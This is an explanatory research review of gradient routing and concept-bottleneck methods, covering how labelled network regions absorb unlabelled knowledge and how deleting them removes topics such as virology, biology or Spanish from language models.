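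A simplified network shows how strong this could be. Suppose the region contributes $r$ to the right answer and the rest of the network contributes $q$, and training stops when $r + q = 1$. If a fraction $p$ of the topic's examples have labels, the region learns from all of them and the rest from only $1-p$. When both parts learn at a rate that depends only on the remaining error, half the labels give $r = 2/3$ and $q = 1/3$. In a network with two layers, each contribution is a product of two weights, so whichever part is ahead also learns faster. From starting values $r_0$ and $q_0$, the result is

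$$q = q_0\,(r/r_0)^{1-p}.$$

If both start at 0.001, labelling half the data leaves only about 0.03 outside the region. If the developer had instead discarded the labelled half, the rest of the network would eventually have learned everything from the other half.

The calculation assumes that labelled and unlabelled examples need exactly the same feature. That is reasonable if labels are missing at random, but not if the existing labels cover only one part of a broad concept.

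### A split that needed more than labels

Cloud and colleagues first tried routing on an autoencoder for handwritten digits. They reserved half of its 32-number encoding for the digits 0 to 4 and the other half for 5 to 9. They also penalised correlation between the two halves, as well as large values in the encoding, which discourages the network from storing unnecessary information. To test the split, they trained a new decoder to redraw every digit from the second half alone. The table shows its average error per pixel.

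| How the autoencoder learned | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing only, with a separate decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Neither, and no training on 0–4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Routing for 5–9 only, with a stronger penalty | 0.23 | 0.13 |

In the top row, the second half of the encoding holds almost no information about the digits 0 to 4, and the decoder draws nearly the same blur for all of them. But an ordinary autoencoder that had never seen a 0 or a 4 could encode them as well as the digits in its training set, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Routing alone didn't separate the two groups of digits, so the penalties had to discourage the network from keeping features that suited both.

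Every digit in this experiment had a label, so the experiment tests separation rather than absorption. It also shows that part of a network can still contain a concept even when examples of that concept are kept away from that part.

### A dimension trained on one word

Cloud and colleagues tested much narrower labels by training a language model with 303 million parameters on educational web text. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Whenever the next word was "California", they restricted the training signal in layers 6 to 18 to the first of these numbers.

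The researchers then ranked the model's vocabulary by how closely each word's output direction matched that dimension. "California" came first, and the top 300 included Yosemite, Hollywood, Schwarzenegger and almonds, although none of these words had been routed. Adding a number to the dimension made the model write about California in four of five printed samples, while none of the five samples without the edit mentioned it.

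But the dimension is not specific to California. Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona rank above Sacramento, California's capital, and the list also contains Japan, Kenya and "timeout". One edited sample described California's wine industry as the third largest in Florida. Someone who took the dimension to mean "California" would often be wrong, because it often indicates only an American state or a place.

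The ranking is also weak evidence that routing gathered these words, because an ordinary language model would probably place Oregon near California too, just as the colour transformers learned the colour cube without an anchor. Routing may only have moved words that were already close together onto a chosen axis.

### Removing stories about trees

Deletion tests absorption better because it shows what the rest of the network learned. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, a fifth of which contained words such as "tree" or "forest". They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and routed the tree stories to these neurons. They then deleted the neurons and repaired the damage by briefly training the model on 64 other stories.

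The researchers varied the share of tree stories with labels. Whenever some labels were missing, routing raised the loss on tree stories more than any other method, including retraining from scratch without the labelled stories. Routing's advantage remained after they retrained the model on 64 tree stories to see whether the knowledge would return. A control model with the same extra neurons but no routing hardly changed when they deleted the neurons.

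A competing design supports the middle step of their explanation. It had one set of neurons for tree stories and another for everything else, with only one set active at a time. Unless every tree story was labelled, deleting the tree neurons made this model *better* at tree stories. The tree neurons were inactive on unlabelled stories, so the other neurons had to learn about trees.

The drawback was a higher loss on all other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of data routed. In one sample whose prompt did not mention trees, the model wrote that a girl "saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

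The region also held more than trees. Cloud and colleagues routed each word according to how much more often it occurred in tree stories than in others. "Bird" was about four times as common in tree stories, so the method partly routed birds too. This is reasonable for removing tree stories, but it makes the region a poor indicator of whether a story mentions a tree.

### Twenty words about viruses

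The most realistic of these experiments used a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces, among them "virus", "DNA", "bacteria" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They wanted to know whether deleting those neurons would remove knowledge of virology in general.

At first it raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology papers (by 1.69), so the probability of the correct next word fell by a typical factor of about seven on web text and five on the papers. The researchers then trained the model briefly on web text, and afterwards on two virology papers to test whether the knowledge came back easily. The remaining increase in loss was 0.182 for virology and 0.032 for web text. Leaving out the 20 routed words lowered the virology figure only to 0.171, so the damage was not confined to those words.

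This is the best evidence from the study that narrow labels can gather something broader. But the repair used web text, so it would favour web text over virology even if the deleted neurons had nothing to do with viruses. Deleting 80 ordinary neurons per layer and repairing the model in the same way would show how much of the gap comes from the repair.

### How much knowledge escapes the region

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes the method in two ways. The original mask disturbs learning in earlier layers and still lets topic examples change some weights outside the region. The new version, selective gradient masking, computes the full gradient for these examples and then cancels the updates to every weight outside the region. It also switches the region off for some examples known not to concern the topic, so the rest of the network learns to work without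 it.

They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove, and hid some of the Spanish labels. To measure how much Spanish escaped deletion, they estimated how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to predict Spanish as well as the network did after deletion. When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabelled, that portion came to 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After deletion, the network predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the escaped share was about 0.7%. If the labelled text had simply been discarded, the share would be 100% by definition.

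In Shilov and colleagues' largest model, with 64 million parameters, the share of information that ended up outside the labelled part stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. This share fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although the labelled part kept the same number of neurons and so became a smaller fraction of the network. They call this share leakage, but it is the reverse of leakage in a concept bottleneck.

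This measure may make the method look more effective than it is, because deleting the region can make Spanish words so improbable that the loss is high even if the network retains some of what it learned about Spanish. The researchers correct for this elsewhere but left the correction out here to simplify the comparison between sizes.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. In a model trained with complete labels, they turned off all the masks and measured which weights each new example would change. Spanish examples mainly changed the Spanish region, as the theory predicts. But the weights outside that region received updates of similar size from both languages. They suspect that the direction of those updates matters as well as their size.

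### Biology, and what lies next to it

Unlike Spanish, biology has no clear boundary. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and routed the articles that an automatic classifier had labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Biology also appears in articles about medicine or the environment, so even perfect article labels would have missed some of it.

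They compared routing with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on three related subjects. The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A higher figure means the model lost more knowledge, and a negative figure means it gained some.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and the environment | Culture, geography and history |
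|---|---|---|---|
| Discard biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Discard biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Route biology, then delete the region | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Routing removed the most knowledge of biology and was about as hard to undo as the stricter filter. In both cases, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover the ordinary model's performance. When a standard method was used to remove the knowledge after training, the model needed only 13 million.

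The middle column is harder to interpret because the loss on a medical article doesn't separate its biology from its medicine. Shilov and colleagues see the 38% as a good compromise, in which the model kept much of its medical knowledge but learned less of the biology inside medical articles. The region may have absorbed exactly the biology that the labels missed, or it may have absorbed ordinary medical knowledge too.

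Successful deletion also doesn't prove that the region gathered the whole subject. Before deletion, this model was already so poor at biology that an ordinary one could have matched it with 85% less training. It had failed to learn a large part of the subject, perhaps because the region had only one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer. When the researchers enlarged the region and let biology articles update some shared weights, an ordinary model could have matched the new one with 30% less training before deletion and 88% less after it. This is better evidence of gathering, though deletion removed somewhat less than it had with the smaller region.

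### Larger models with half the labels missing

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each topic its own small module beside the main network. The topics are virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A labelled batch of text always trains its topic's module but only sometimes trains the main network. Unlabelled text trains the main network and all the modules.

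Researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model with half the labels hidden, then switched off every module. The model predicted text on the four topics as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Filtering out the labelled text instead gave 85%, because the main network still learned from the unlabelled half. Both methods only slightly worsened prediction of general text, where the figures were 96% for the modules and 99% for filtering. Much of what helps predict a virology paper is ordinary English, so the 60% doesn't mean that most of the specialist knowledge survived.

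Because these models were tested only with the modules off, the result shows that less knowledge reached the main network but doesn't establish that the modules held it. Roland and colleagues consider absorption a likely explanation but say it still needs direct investigation. Their larger models, up to 5 billion parameters, closely matched filtering but were trained with complete labels.

The missing half of the labels was also chosen at random. A developer is more likely to miss a particular kind of document, such as virology written as fiction, and then the labelled examples may not contain the features needed for the unlabelled ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since tested routing under supervision that systematically misses some cases. However, it tested behaviours learned by reinforcement rather than topics, in models of up to 8 billion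 parameters. Its largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained by supervised fine-tuning instead.

### Named concepts inside a language model

Developers who want to read a model's concepts as well as delete them need a separate number for each concept. Three designs differ in how they handle what the labels don't cover.

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, leave no remainder. They took a small six-layer sentence encoder whose representations have 384 dimensions and chose 100 concepts from Wikipedia's categories. Their layer scores each sentence by its similarity to the concepts' own representations, rebuilds the sentence's representation from the 100 scores, and passes it on. No concept labels are needed. If $M$ contains the concepts' directions and $M^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse, the layer computes

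$$h' = M^{\dagger} M h.$$

Anything in $h$ outside the span of the 100 directions is lost, so no information can bypass the concepts. After some retraining of the later layers, accuracy on three classification tasks stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original model's or slightly exceeded it.

We can learn little about the concepts themselves from that result. The formula depends only on the space that the 100 directions span, so any other 100 directions spanning the same space would give the same outputs. A score for "politics" can also reflect whatever else lies along the politics direction.

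In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) attached a sparse autoencoder to the internal activity of GPT-2, a small, older language model. Six features had labels for the kind of fact a question asked about, such as a person's university or birth date, and another 10,000 were free to represent the rest of the activity. They first trained the autoencoder without labels, then trained it further to tie each kind of fact to its feature. A penalty on correlation discouraged the free features from duplicating the labelled ones.

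The researchers tested control by activating the wrong feature, such as the one for universities when the question asked for someone's birth date. In 85% of cases, the model gave the answer that matched the activated feature. Without the correlation penalty, this success rate fell to 5%, although the right labelled feature was still the most active one for 69% of questions in unfamiliar wording. Yang, Guo and colleagues conclude that the concept had leaked into the free features. A labelled feature can therefore indicate a concept fairly well but be almost useless for controlling it.

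The test used invented biographies and a complete list of question types, so it doesn't show whether labelling part of a concept gathers the rest. The penalty pushes copies of the concept out of the free features, but it doesn't stop the labelled feature from also holding other information.

### Steerling's concepts and what remains

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes the largest of these systems, a concept bottleneck for language from the company Guide Labs. The model predicts each word from the sum $\hat k + \hat u$, where $\hat k$ combines the labelled concepts and $\hat u$ the free ones. One loss penalises covariance between the two parts, as in Cheung and colleagues' autoencoder. Another trains the free part to match what is left of the internal state after subtracting the true labelled concepts.

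The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. If $p_t$ is the concept's predicted probability at word $t$, the model's score for the passage is

$$P = 1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t).$$

A three-word passage scores 0.90 if one word is at 0.9 and the other two are at zero, or if all three are at 0.54. The concept loss therefore doesn't determine whether "legal" marks the legal term or spreads over the whole passage.

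Ismail and colleagues also leave unclear how they treat missing labels. They say that a missing label means "unknown", not "absent", but their loss compares the concept's score with a label of 0 or 1. If missing labels count as 0, training would lower the score on the passages that absorption is supposed to gather.

They report that the two parts became more independent as models grew, and that probes detected labelled concepts better from the labelled part than from the remainder. This is encouraging, but the remainder could still contain enough of a concept to affect the output.

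Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports that the finished model, Steerling-8B, has about 33,000 labelled concepts and 100,000 that it learned without labels. It also has a residual for whatever neither group captures, so information can bypass the concepts. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the predictions of larger models rely more on concepts and less on the residual. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

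A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that the named concepts might look meaningful without affecting the model's decisions. The design partly addresses this, since each active concept adds a known amount to the score of every possible next word. But that amount may be small compared with what the discovered concepts add, so the objection could still apply to any particular answer.

### When absorption is leakage

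In both absorption and leakage, unlabelled information ends up in a labelled part of the network. This can help a developer remove a topic, which requires that as little of the topic as possible remain outside that part. It can also make a dimension harder to read as a single concept, because the dimension may then encode other information too.

The removal experiments mostly measure what remains outside the supervised dimensions. By that standard, the evidence that these dimensions absorb the whole concept is fairly good when the missing labels are a random sample, and much weaker when the labels cover only part of the concept. Where the experiments do show what the dimensions absorbed, it was broader than the label and included birds along with trees, and Oregon along with California.

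Some of this breadth is legitimate. Birds are more common in stories about trees, so even a perfect tree detector would carry some information about birds. The leakage scores for concept bottlenecks account for such correlations by comparing a dimension with the concept's true value. Biology has no agreed true value, and a developer who had one for every document would have little need for absorption.

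Breadth is also a drawback for removal, as the loss in medicine and chemistry suggests, but a developer may accept it if the topic is dangerous enough. Cloud and colleagues also propose monitoring the region and restricting access when it becomes strongly active, and breadth is a bigger problem for that use. Monitoring a virology region that had absorbed general medicine might catch dangerous requests that no label anticipated, but it would also flag a nurse's question about vaccines.
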